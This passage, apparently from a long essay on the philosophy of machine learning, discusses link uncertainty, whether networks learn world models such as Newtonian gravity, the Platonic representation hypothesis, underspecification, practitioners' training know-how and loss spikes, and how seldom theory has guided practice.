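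Ayonrinde and Jaburi also apply the argument to interpretability researchers' explanations of a network. These explanations refer to features, which are variables in the network's computation that researchers cannot see directly and have to posit, as physicists posited subatomic particles. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the activations (the units' numerical outputs) at every layer. Suppose too that the activations carry information about some property of the input, that removing this information makes the network worse at its task, and that inserting it where it does not belong causes the expected mistake. They argue that it would be a great coincidence if such an explanation did not roughly match what the network does. They concede that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak to establish this.

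The argument is more convincing for features than for the outside world, because researchers can change any activation and repeat the experiment exactly. But a real feature need not correspond to anything the network's users care about. For example, a network that reads chest X-rays might contain a real feature for the make of the scanner.

### Link uncertainty

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a lack of evidence connecting an opaque network to the phenomenon, rather than the opacity itself, stops people from using the network to understand the world. She calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty".

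She begins with a much simpler model. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether people's preferences about their neighbours alone could segregate a city. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. Whenever more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the closest empty square. When no more coins had to move, the board was segregated. This showed how segregation could arise. Explaining how it arose in an actual city required evidence about real people's preferences, which researchers did not collect until many years later. Knowing more about the model, such as its programming language, would not have helped.

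Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. The first, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. Its developers trained it on the records of about 700,000 people and tested its predictions of 78 medical problems on 76,214 patients. It was more accurate than competing models but had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes. The developers suspected this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a record of the tests did not help identify who would develop it. Sullivan thinks this suggests that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, so link uncertainty remains high.

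A network that recognizes melanoma from photographs of skin has a much stronger link, because doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. The link is weakest for a network that guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. With five pictures of each person, it could tell which of two people was gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones.

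All three networks are opaque, so comparing them shows that the link matters but cannot show that opacity doesn't matter. Sullivan's critics also object to the analogy with Schelling. Schelling chose his model's rule and could reason about its consequences, whereas nobody chose the rules that a network learns in training, and they are too complicated to reason with. The critics argue that explaining a phenomenon with a network therefore requires understanding the network better than anyone now does.

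A well-known medical example supports them. A model trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records, but only because hospitals had given the patients with asthma more intensive care. Doctors who relied on the model to send them home would have put them in danger. Researchers found the problem by looking at how a model used asthma, not by measuring overall accuracy. People therefore often have to understand a model to reduce link uncertainty, so Sullivan cannot separate the two obstacles as cleanly as her argument requires.

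### Toy models and phenomenological models

Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* later developed the comparison with Schelling into a general view. She argues that learned models work like toy models, which are simple and highly idealized but still refer to something real. Networks are complex, but they also idealize, as the melanoma network does by working on photographs shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels. Such distortions need not prevent a model from representing its target. A photograph of Barack Obama with the colours inverted looks less like him than an ordinary one, but anyone who knows about the inversion can learn the same things from it.

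Reading a network this way takes two steps. An interpretability method translates the weights into features that people recognize, and a further key translates those features into claims about moles. Sullivan makes a substantial concession to her critics by allowing that the right key may be unknown, and that opacity might start to be a problem here. She proposes judging networks by whether their idealizations fail, but leaves a full account of failure for later work.

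Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, also classes networks as highly idealized models. Their inputs and outputs stand for definite things, such as a player's height and points per game. In a linear regression, nearly everything in between stands for something too, but Duede finds no good reason to think that this is true of a network's units. In one study, chemists trained a network to predict the energy involved in forming a material. They reported that its first layer grouped the elements by their positions in the periodic table, and took this as a sign that it had learned chemistry. Duede objects that they assumed what they needed to show, that the layers represent chemical facts. He adds that retraining the network or altering a single weight can change what any unit contributes. His view conflicts with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's realism about representations.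 But Duede was judging the evidence available in 2023, and successful interventions of the kind they describe would count against his view.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, rejects the comparison with toy models and thinks that Sullivan overstates how much networks explain. Schelling started with a mechanism and little data, while the developers of Deep Patient had plenty of data and no mechanism. Jensen prefers to call learned models phenomenological models, which describe how observed quantities depend on one another without saying what produces the dependence. A tide table compiled from past high waters is an older example. Jensen argues that because such models already rest on observations, their users are uncertain about causal mechanisms, not about the link between model and phenomenon. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*,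 also compare learned models to phenomenological models, and argue that people who build learned models mostly do not draw on the theory of the field they work in.

Jensen's description fits Deep Patient better than Sullivan's does, because doctors mainly lack an explanation of why its correlations hold. But Jensen's description fits only within the range of the data. In the mountains, which are outside that range, the storm network's users cannot rely on the correlations either.

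### Disputes about words and disputes about evidence

Some of these disagreements are about what "understanding" means. If it is enough to know which medical records tend to go with which diseases, Deep Patient already provides some understanding, and its opacity hardly matters. But it provides very little if understanding means knowing why people fall ill. Sullivan's critics accept that networks can give understanding in the weaker sense, and no experiment could show which sense is right. The choice between "link uncertainty" and "mechanism uncertainty" is also partly a choice of words, since researchers would often run the same clinical trials to reduce either.

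Researchers can use evidence to investigate whether a particular network's units correspond to anything in the world and whether its accuracy survives a change of conditions. Van Fraassen's dispute with the realists is harder because it concerns theories with all the same observable consequences. Learned models rarely raise that problem, since rival accounts usually differ in something observable. The three accounts of the protein, for example, differ in what they predict the drug would do.

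How much anyone needs to believe a model also depends on what they use it for. A hospital can forecast how many beds it will need next month from the protein level without any opinion about what causes the disease, but a company deciding whether to develop a drug that lowers the protein needs to judge whether the protein is a cause.

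## Do networks that predict well learn how the world works?

Accuracy alone does not show whether a network has learned the mechanism behind its data. Researchers can test this by training a network on a system whose mechanism they already know. Planetary motion is a natural choice because astronomers could predict it before anyone could explain it. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Astronomers could use his ellipses to predict where Mars would be, but the ellipses did not explain why it moved that way and applied only to orbits. Newton later derived them from a law of gravitation that also applies to falling apples and the tides.

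### Accurate orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the paths of planets. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded the positions of each planet and its sun at regular intervals. The transformer, which had 109 million weights, received only these positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions (R² above 0.9999).

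In Newtonian mechanics, what happens next depends only on a system's state: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned the mechanics would draw on the state whenever it had to generalize from very little data, as a physicist would. A few examples fit countless rules, so any learning procedure must favour some rules over others, and this tendency is its inductive bias. Their inductive bias probe tests for it as follows:

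1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a weighted sum of positions and velocities, and compute it for 100 examples.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on those examples, which means training it a little further to predict the new quantity.
3. Record what the copy predicts for other orbits.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of examples, and check whether orbits in similar states tend to get similar predictions.

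The transformer did badly. It often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues then tested for gravity directly. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the transformer on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that matches a set of numbers, to find out what law its predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws. In one of them the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. When they gave another model the true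 states, the same search found Newton's law every time.

A formula search always produces a formula, and we would expect a nonsensical one if the transformer's predictions followed no simple law. These formulas therefore don't show that the transformer had adopted them as laws. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it behaved like a collection of rules of thumb, each suited to a different part of the data.

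They found something similar with Othello, where two players take turns placing tiles on a board of 64 squares. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed a legal next move. For the probe, the researchers gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the networks on a few examples. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same board should then get the same label. A transformer trained on 20 million games was no better at matching these labels than one with no prior training on games.

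When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. The network had apparently learned enough about the board to choose a legal move, which was all its training required. The researchers also tested networks on a much simpler problem, in which a walker steps left or right along a short line. They did well on the probe when the line had only two or three positions, and worse when it had more.

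### Kepler's method or Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the orbit transformer had failed, and identified three problems in its design.

One was the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 slots, each about two million kilometres wide, and the transformer treated every slot as a separate word. At the start of training, neighbouring slots had nothing in common, so the transformer had to learn from the data which slots were next to each other. It never fully did. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates back from its internal numbers with a linear formula, they got an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that does not know where the planets are cannot work out the distances that gravity depends on. Using fewer slots helps. In a simplified experiment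 with V slots and D training tokens (recorded positions), the error in the recovered coordinates followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

so doubling the number of slots required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. The simpler solution is to give the transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

That also worsens the buildup of errors when a network predicts a long path. Each predicted position becomes an input for the next, so small errors grow until the planet crashes into the sun or flies off into space. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network had to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, the network predicted better with ordinary numbers than with slots, however much training data they used.

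The third problem was that the transformer could look too far back. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is roughly

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and a(t), the acceleration due to gravity, bends it. A network that calculates the acceleration therefore needs only two past positions. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

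The network's method depended on how many past positions it was given. When it was given 100, Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal numbers almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the forces less well (about 0.9). When it was given two, they could read the forces almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse less well (0.9).

The network that fitted ellipses made the better predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked Kepler's method over Newton's. The difference could matter if a collision knocked the planet onto a new path. A network that calculates forces would need only two positions from the new path, while one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would keep mixing the old path with the new. Liu and colleagues expect a network that has learned the mechanism to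 work better in unfamiliar conditions, but they offer this only as speculation.

Their results show that the original failure was not inherent in transformers. The results are weaker evidence that a transformer could discover an unknown law, because the researchers chose a window of two positions knowing that two are enough in Newton's mechanics. Their simulated suns also all had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how gravity depends on mass. Being able to read forces from a network's internal numbers also does not show that the network would use those forces in a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested.

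### Do different networks arrive at the same picture of the world?

Researchers have no equivalent of Newton's laws for photographs or sentences to compare a network with, but they can compare networks with one another. If networks trained on very different data end up alike, the reason may be that the same world produced the data. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are becoming alike for this reason, and are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They compare the idea to convergent realism, the view that science is getting closer to the truth.

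A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation of that input. The lists from two networks may differ in length and meaning, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network represents as similar. They used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision network represented most similarly. They then found the ten other captions that a language network represented as most similar to the picture's caption. The score was the fraction of the ten pictures whose own captions were among the ten captions, so two matches gave a score of 0.2. Unrelated networks would average about 0.01.

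Language models that predicted text better agreed more closely with vision networks, even though many of the vision networks had never been trained on text. But the highest agreement scores were only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

They gave several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also gave a mathematical argument about an idealized world. Certain networks learn to make the similarity of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

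log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If pictures and words were both perfect records of the same events, these probabilities would be the same for both, and so would the similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and words are not perfect records. No photograph conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech."

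Even complete convergence of this kind would not amount to knowing how the world works, because the formula gives the same value when a and b are swapped. A falling barometer and a storm would get a high similarity, but that number would not show whether either one causes the other.

#### Correcting the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large networks can look alike for reasons unrelated to the world. On measures that compare all the similarities between items, not just the nearest neighbours, even unrelated networks score above zero, and the score rises as the networks use more numbers to represent each item. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two networks with 30 layers each, this means reporting the highest of 900 scores, which may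 be high by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and redid the whole calculation each time, including the search for the best layers. They set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and converted each real score s into (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s was below τ. For example, if τ is 0.40, a raw score of 0.55 becomes 0.25.

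Across 204 pairs of networks, this removed most of the apparent global convergence. The correlation between one common global measure and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge only on which items are close to each other.

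With just 1,024 items, however, the closest ones may not be very close. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. For one pair of networks, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data kept agreeing. Given a picture of a car, a vision network may find another car in the same pose, while a language network finds a caption about the same model of car. The overlap held steady only when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. They conclude that vision and language networks agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far, and it is a much weaker claim than the original hypothesis.

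#### The replies of July and September 2026

In July, Landau and Keren (2026) raised a philosophical objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They argue that agreement between two networks does not settle what either represents, drawing on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. We cannot tell from correlation alone whether the state means "dog" and is sometimes mistaken, or means "dog or badly lit horse" and is always right. One answer is to look at what the rest of the system uses the state for. Landau and Keren think researchers should do the same with networks, by finding out how internal states contribute to success and failure at particular tasks.

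Their objection applies to the claim that networks are converging on reality, but not to the more modest claim about shared statistics. It also matters in practice, since two networks might agree closely only because both rely on the same irrelevant clue.

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Their local measure used only which items were neighbours, while their global measures depended on exact similarities or distances. You, Jang and colleagues devised a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items, and then counted the links that two networks shared. This overlap also grew with the size of the networks, and remained after the correction for chance. When they also required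 the distances to agree closely, scores on both the local and the global measure fell to about 6% of their former level.

Their distinction between relationships and distances is useful, but the new measure is less global than it sounds. The shortest set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total, so it is unsurprising that the two measures were almost perfectly correlated (0.97). You and colleagues also used the same 1,024 items, so their result does not answer Koepke's objection.

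Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, points out that a single caption describes only part of a scene, so a language model that is sensitive to wording will seem to agree less with a vision network. On single captions, a small text network with 22 million weights scored higher than every language model with seven billion. When Kutlu corrected for wording by using several captions per scene, the small network fell behind one family of language models on a set of video clips. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two networks share by the whole set of agreement tests they pass.

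### Equal scores, different networks

Networks can also differ in ways that an ordinary test does not detect. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data. This is the Rashomon effect again, and they showed how much the differences between such networks can matter when conditions change.

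D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the same photographs, varying only the random choices made during training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then stress-tested the copies on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs. The average fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Two networks with nearly the same ordinary score could easily score 17% and 22% on the pixelated photographs, and the ordinary scores did not reliably predict which would do better.

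Here several solutions fit the data, and chance determined which one each network learned. Some networks for diagnosing skin cancer relied on a misleading clue in the data, the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious moles. Identically trained networks should all pick up a clue like that and fail in much the same way, so such a clue cannot fully explain the differences here.

The clearest illustration is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate

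β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the average number of days for which they are infectious. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.2 per day. It is also 0.2 if β is 0.7 and D is 2. The two versions fit the early case counts equally well, but in the first about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second fewer than 5%. More early case counts would hardly help to choose between them. A study of how long patients remain infectious would, which is why epidemiologists add such knowledge to their models.

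D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger network that had first been trained on 300 million images. It was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on both pixelated and low-contrast photographs. Its copies differed less than ResNet-50's on pixelated photographs but more on low-contrast ones, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points instead of 0.8.

Later experiments found the same thing in other settings. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on the five-position version of the walker problem, and all of them chose a legal move every time. Yet they scored between 0.48 and 0.78 for treating the same position alike, where 1 is perfect. Othello networks that did better on the probe were also better at learning new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which player had more tiles. Koepke and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Smith, Kumar and their colleagues, in which networks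 behave alike although their internal representations do not match.

These findings are compatible with some convergence. Two networks can both group cars with other vehicles and still differ in how well they recognize a car in a pixelated photograph. The range of possible solutions may narrow as networks learn more tasks, as Huh and colleagues expect, but only in respects that affect performance on those tasks. The orbit transformer, trained on 20 billion tokens, did not need the law of gravity to predict where the planets would go.

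## What do practitioners know when they can train a network?

People who train large networks know which settings have worked before, how to test a change with little compute, and what a failing run looks like, but they often cannot explain why the settings work. A few teams now publish detailed accounts of their training runs, including the failures. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights. The run took nearly a month on 384 processors and used 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

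### Choosing the settings

Engineers have to choose a learning rate, the step size η in the training rule. Hugging Face tried four values on a model with 1 billion weights. At 0.0001 the model learned slowly, and at 0.05 the loss shot up almost immediately and never came back down. Values of 0.0005 and 0.005 both worked. In trials of the full-sized model, 0.0003 did slightly better than 0.0002, but the team chose 0.0002 because it thought the higher rate was riskier over a long training run.

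The learning rate also changes during the run. Engineers usually raise it from near zero over the first few thousand steps and lower it later so that the weights can settle. For years most teams lowered it gradually along a cosine curve, which meant deciding the length of the run in advance. Hugging Face compared this with holding the rate constant and lowering it only over the last 10% or 20% of training. The final results were about the same, so the team chose the second schedule, which let them extend the run.

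The batch size is the number of tokens a network processes between one update of its weights and the next. Practitioners sometimes choose it on little evidence. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team in Abu Dhabi, describes six language models with up to 375 billion weights. The team first planned a batch of 67 million tokens for the largest model, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had used a similar one. It halved that batch after testing scaled-down batches on three small models. In those tests, halving the batch lowered the training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%. On held-out text, the loss fell by 1.1% for one model and 0.4% for another, and rose by 0.1% for the third.

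Intuition is a poor guide to the mix of training data. Hugging Face warns that research papers, which might seem like excellent training text, can make small models worse. The team had also read a recommendation to make a quarter of the training text code, but in its own trials that much code hurt the model's English, and it settled on 10%.

There are too many combinations of settings to test them all, so the order of experiments matters. Hugging Face tested one change at a time, starting with well-established ones, and added each change that helped to the baseline for the next test. It tested data mixes in short runs on the full-sized model, because a smaller model might not handle as many languages.

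### What kind of knowledge this is

In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle defended the distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of a learner whose instructor points to a swimmer and correctly says that this is a way to swim. The learner now knows a fact about how to swim but might still drown. Ryle wrote that "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated". Hugging Face similarly calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline", in which the teams that train most often improve fastest.

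When Hugging Face replaced the software that fed text to SmolLM3, the loss curve became a little noisier. This reminded the engineers of a bug from a few years earlier, when their software had not shuffled text properly. They found that the new software read long files straight through, so one bad file could fill a whole batch. An engineer who had never seen the earlier curve might well have ignored the noise. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. His most cited sentence, according to You On AI's *Michael Polanyi*, is "We can know more than we can tell." But people can later put some of this knowledge into words. Hugging Face has now described the noisy curve and its cause, so other teams can look for the same thing.

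Much of what a training team knows is easier to write down. The engineer Walter Vincenti studied aircraft design for his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. *The Nature of Technological Knowledge* lists the six kinds of knowledge he found, and each has a fairly clear counterpart in training a network.

| Vincenti's category | A counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | The transformer |
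| Criteria and specifications | The model must fit on a phone |
| Theoretical tools | Calculus and statistics |
| Quantitative data | Learning rates that worked at each model size |
| Practical considerations | Keep a spare machine loaded with the data |
| Design procedures | Which experiments to run first |

Theory is only one of the six. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti (2001) described how engineers use experiments to find out how well a theory will work in design.

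### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss during training. Some spikes last a few steps and do no harm, while others ruin the network. In 2022 Google engineers saw about 20 of them while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that they got past each one by returning to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network, from about 100 steps earlier and skipping the data that had triggered the spike. When the engineers trained on the same data from a different checkpoint, no spike occurred, so the spikes came from a combination of particular data and particular weights, not from bad data alone.

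Teams still go back to earlier checkpoints when the loss jumps, though *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes software that instead skips the update and mixes the same data back in later. The K2 team usually restarted its largest model from the latest checkpoint, but in 40 cases it went back further. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team restarted from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked at nearly the same place. The run got past it only after the team went back to step 196,000. More spikes followed, and the run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before going back to step 200,000 got it through. The team deliberately set no limit on repeated restarts, because they alert an engineer, who then decides how far back to go.

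The team also looked for a warning sign in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss slopes. The norm rose only in the last ten steps before a spike, when the spike may already have begun. The spikes also came later in training than expected. In the team's previous model, *K2-V2* (2025), the vast majority came in the first 40% of training, but in the most similar new model only 52% did. The team suspects that spikes continued late into the run because the learning rate was held constant, a convenient schedule that Hugging Face also chose.

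Marin, an open project at Stanford, searched longer for a cure. Its engineers had trained a model with 8 billion weights, changing the recipe as they went because they didn't fully know the best one at the start. They then used much the same recipe for a model with 32 billion weights. The larger model's loss spiked far more often, although at first it recovered quickly. The engineers noticed that unusually large updates always came before the spikes, so they limited the size of the gradients, then the size of the updates, and then skipped suspicious updates, but these changes at best made the spikes milder.

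By step 80,000 none of these measures could prevent the spikes. The engineers rebuilt the stored history of updates, which helped for a few thousand steps. They then tried a different optimizer, the procedure that turns slopes into weight updates, but that failed too. Finally they added QK-Norm, which rescales the numbers a transformer compares to determine which earlier tokens are relevant. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

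Marin's engineers added QK-Norm to their network and the spikes stopped, so they had learned something about what the spikes depended on. They still could not explain why an earlier trial with 70 billion weights had been stable without it, and they admitted to "some hubris" after their success with the smaller model. In *QK-Norm*, Raschka describes a similar uncertainty about OLMo 2, another open model. Its developers added QK-Norm and also moved other rescaling steps, so it is hard to tell how much each change reduced the spikes.

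### Several causes for one symptom

Sometimes the data cause the spikes. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to text with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated throughout. But *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) could not trace its spikes to any particular data. The researchers tested other possible causes one by one and found that numerical precision made no difference. They prevented the spikes by moving the rescaling steps and changing one optimizer setting.

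Precision does matter for a different kind of failure. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, studied runs that look healthy for a long time and then fail permanently. A language model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. AdamW, the optimizer most teams use, makes the average score drift, but this drift does harm only because computers round numbers. In the 16-bit format that many teams use for training, neighbouring numbers are less than 0.01 apart between 1 and 2, but 2 apart between 256 and 512. Scores of 1 and 1.5 stay distinct, while scores of 300 and 300.5 both become 300, so the model wrongly gives the two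 tokens the same probability.

When Chen and colleagues lowered the precision of the final layer, the runs failed sooner. With 32-bit numbers, they stayed stable. Several known remedies also kept the rounding error small, including a penalty on large scores that the PaLM team introduced in 2022. Engineers had used that penalty for years without this explanation of why it worked.

The experiments used fairly small models, with high learning rates to provoke the failures. Chen and colleagues also studied brief spikes and found that skipping the data that triggered them only postponed the next one. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the mechanism behind spikes in large runs as an open problem.

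### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, when he and Ben Recht received an award for an earlier paper, Ali Rahimi of Google told a major conference that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Recht (2017) explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that they used the word to describe a way of working that produces practical results, not as an insult. They were worried about the growing gap between what the field could do and what it understood.

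Yann LeCun of Facebook found the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he agreed that understanding is good, but argued that inventing new methods is another important goal and that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. He compared keeping to methods that theory already covers with looking for lost car keys under a streetlight. The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) takes its title from this image.

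LeCun's historical point is a good reason not to wait for a theory before using a method, but a weaker reason to be content without one. Marin's engineers tried five remedies on an expensive run before they found one that worked, and with a theory of the spikes they might have known where to start. Rahimi and Recht were not asking anyone to stop inventing things, so the two sides disagreed more about how urgently the field needed understanding than about its value.

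### Where recipes transfer and where they break

Recipe knowledge is most reliable for networks that resemble earlier ones. In experiments on small models, the K2 team found that the best learning rate falls roughly with the square root of the number of weights N that the network uses for each token:

η ∝ 1/√N

One of the team's models has about 8.5 times as many weights as another, so under the rule its learning rate should be about 2.9 times lower. The team chose 0.00015 for the larger model and 0.0004 for the smaller, a ratio of about 2.7. Theorists have derived related rules, but the team fitted this one to its experiments.

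Four of the K2 models, trained by the same recipe on the same text, had loss curves of nearly the same shape, but their stability varied much more. The team had to restart from a checkpoint earlier than the latest one once for the model with 3.7 billion weights, 43 times for the one with 7 billion and 13 times for the one with 32 billion. The last two received the same data in the same order. The team could predict the general course of the loss from the recipe, but not how often a run would become unstable.

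A recipe can also contain a mistake that nobody notices. After 1 trillion tokens, SmolLM3's loss curve looked fine, but the model was scoring worse than an older one with about half as many weights had scored at the same stage. The engineers discovered that the software they used to split the network between processors was giving each part the same random starting numbers. All their trials of the 3-billion-weight model had split the network too, so comparing those trials had not revealed the problem. They fixed it and started again. The bug may also explain why Muon, a newer optimizer that had beaten AdamW on a model with 1 billion weights, failed more often with 3 billion, but the team has not confirmed this.

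Some improvements come from tuning rather than from the new method. Efron warned Breiman that researchers put more effort into tuning new methods than old ones, and this also happens with optimizers. Hugging Face advises a separate search for good settings for each optimizer, so a fair comparison takes more work. Chen and colleagues replaced AdamW in the final layer with a simpler optimizer and got a lower loss. When they tuned AdamW just as much, changing one setting closed much of the gap, though the simpler optimizer remained more stable at the highest learning rate. Chance can also mislead people. Hugging Face stopped using one test of long documents on its unfinished models because training runs that differed only in their random numbers got different scores.

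### When AI agents find the recipe

In early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent look for faster ways to train a small language model. It ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, according to Fortune (2026). When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11% faster. At least some of the gains therefore carried over to a nearby scale, but this is no evidence that they would help a model the size of K2's largest. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success with a group of specialized agents.

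Karpathy has a list of 20 changes that work. Anyone can copy them without understanding them, as with Marin's use of QK-Norm. But reading the list does not teach the skill that comes from running hundreds of experiments.

Whether the agent has that skill depends partly on what know-how is. Ryle thought that people show know-how in what they do, and by that standard an agent that keeps finding improvements has some. His opponents hold that know-how is knowledge of facts, grasped in a practical way. One of them, Carlotta Pavese, compares this practical grasp to a computer program that breaks a task into steps the system can carry out. An agent's training script fits that description well, but a script that only trains the network cannot find the next improvement.

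An agent can also record the 680 or so experiments that did not help, which few engineers could remember. People could study that record to learn what training speed depends on. But they would get less practice running experiments themselves, the kind of practice that led Hugging Face's engineers to check their shuffling when the loss curve looked noisy.

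## How often has theory told practitioners what to do?

Theorists have seldom told practitioners to do something new that then worked. Even Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), who are optimistic about theory, write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

We can judge each case by asking three questions. Did the theory come before the practice, or did it explain what engineers already did? Did anyone work differently because of it? Did the result hold for much larger networks and data sets?

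Support vector machines, which Breiman admired, do well on the first two counts. Vapnik and his colleagues started from a theory about boundaries with wide gaps and built a method that many practitioners used in the 1990s and 2000s. But the standard version compares every training case with every other, so a million cases need a table with a trillion entries. Neural networks handle large data sets much more easily, and by the mid-2010s they had replaced support vector machines in image and speech recognition.

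### Bounds that fit random labels equally well

Vapnik's work was part of a larger effort to explain generalization, meaning how well a model does on cases it was not trained on. Theorists wanted a guarantee that they could calculate without any test data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a typical one is

test error ≤ training error + √(d / n)

where n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that networks of a given design can label in every possible way. If d is 100 and n is 10,000, the test error is at most 0.1 above the training error. If d is larger than n, the bound only tells us that the error is at most 100%. The practical advice was therefore to keep a model small relative to its data.

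Engineers built huge networks anyway, and these generalized well. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed how little the classical bounds could explain this success. They took a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes and replaced every label with a random one. A network with 1.65 million weights still learned all the training labels, with no change to its training settings.

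| Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
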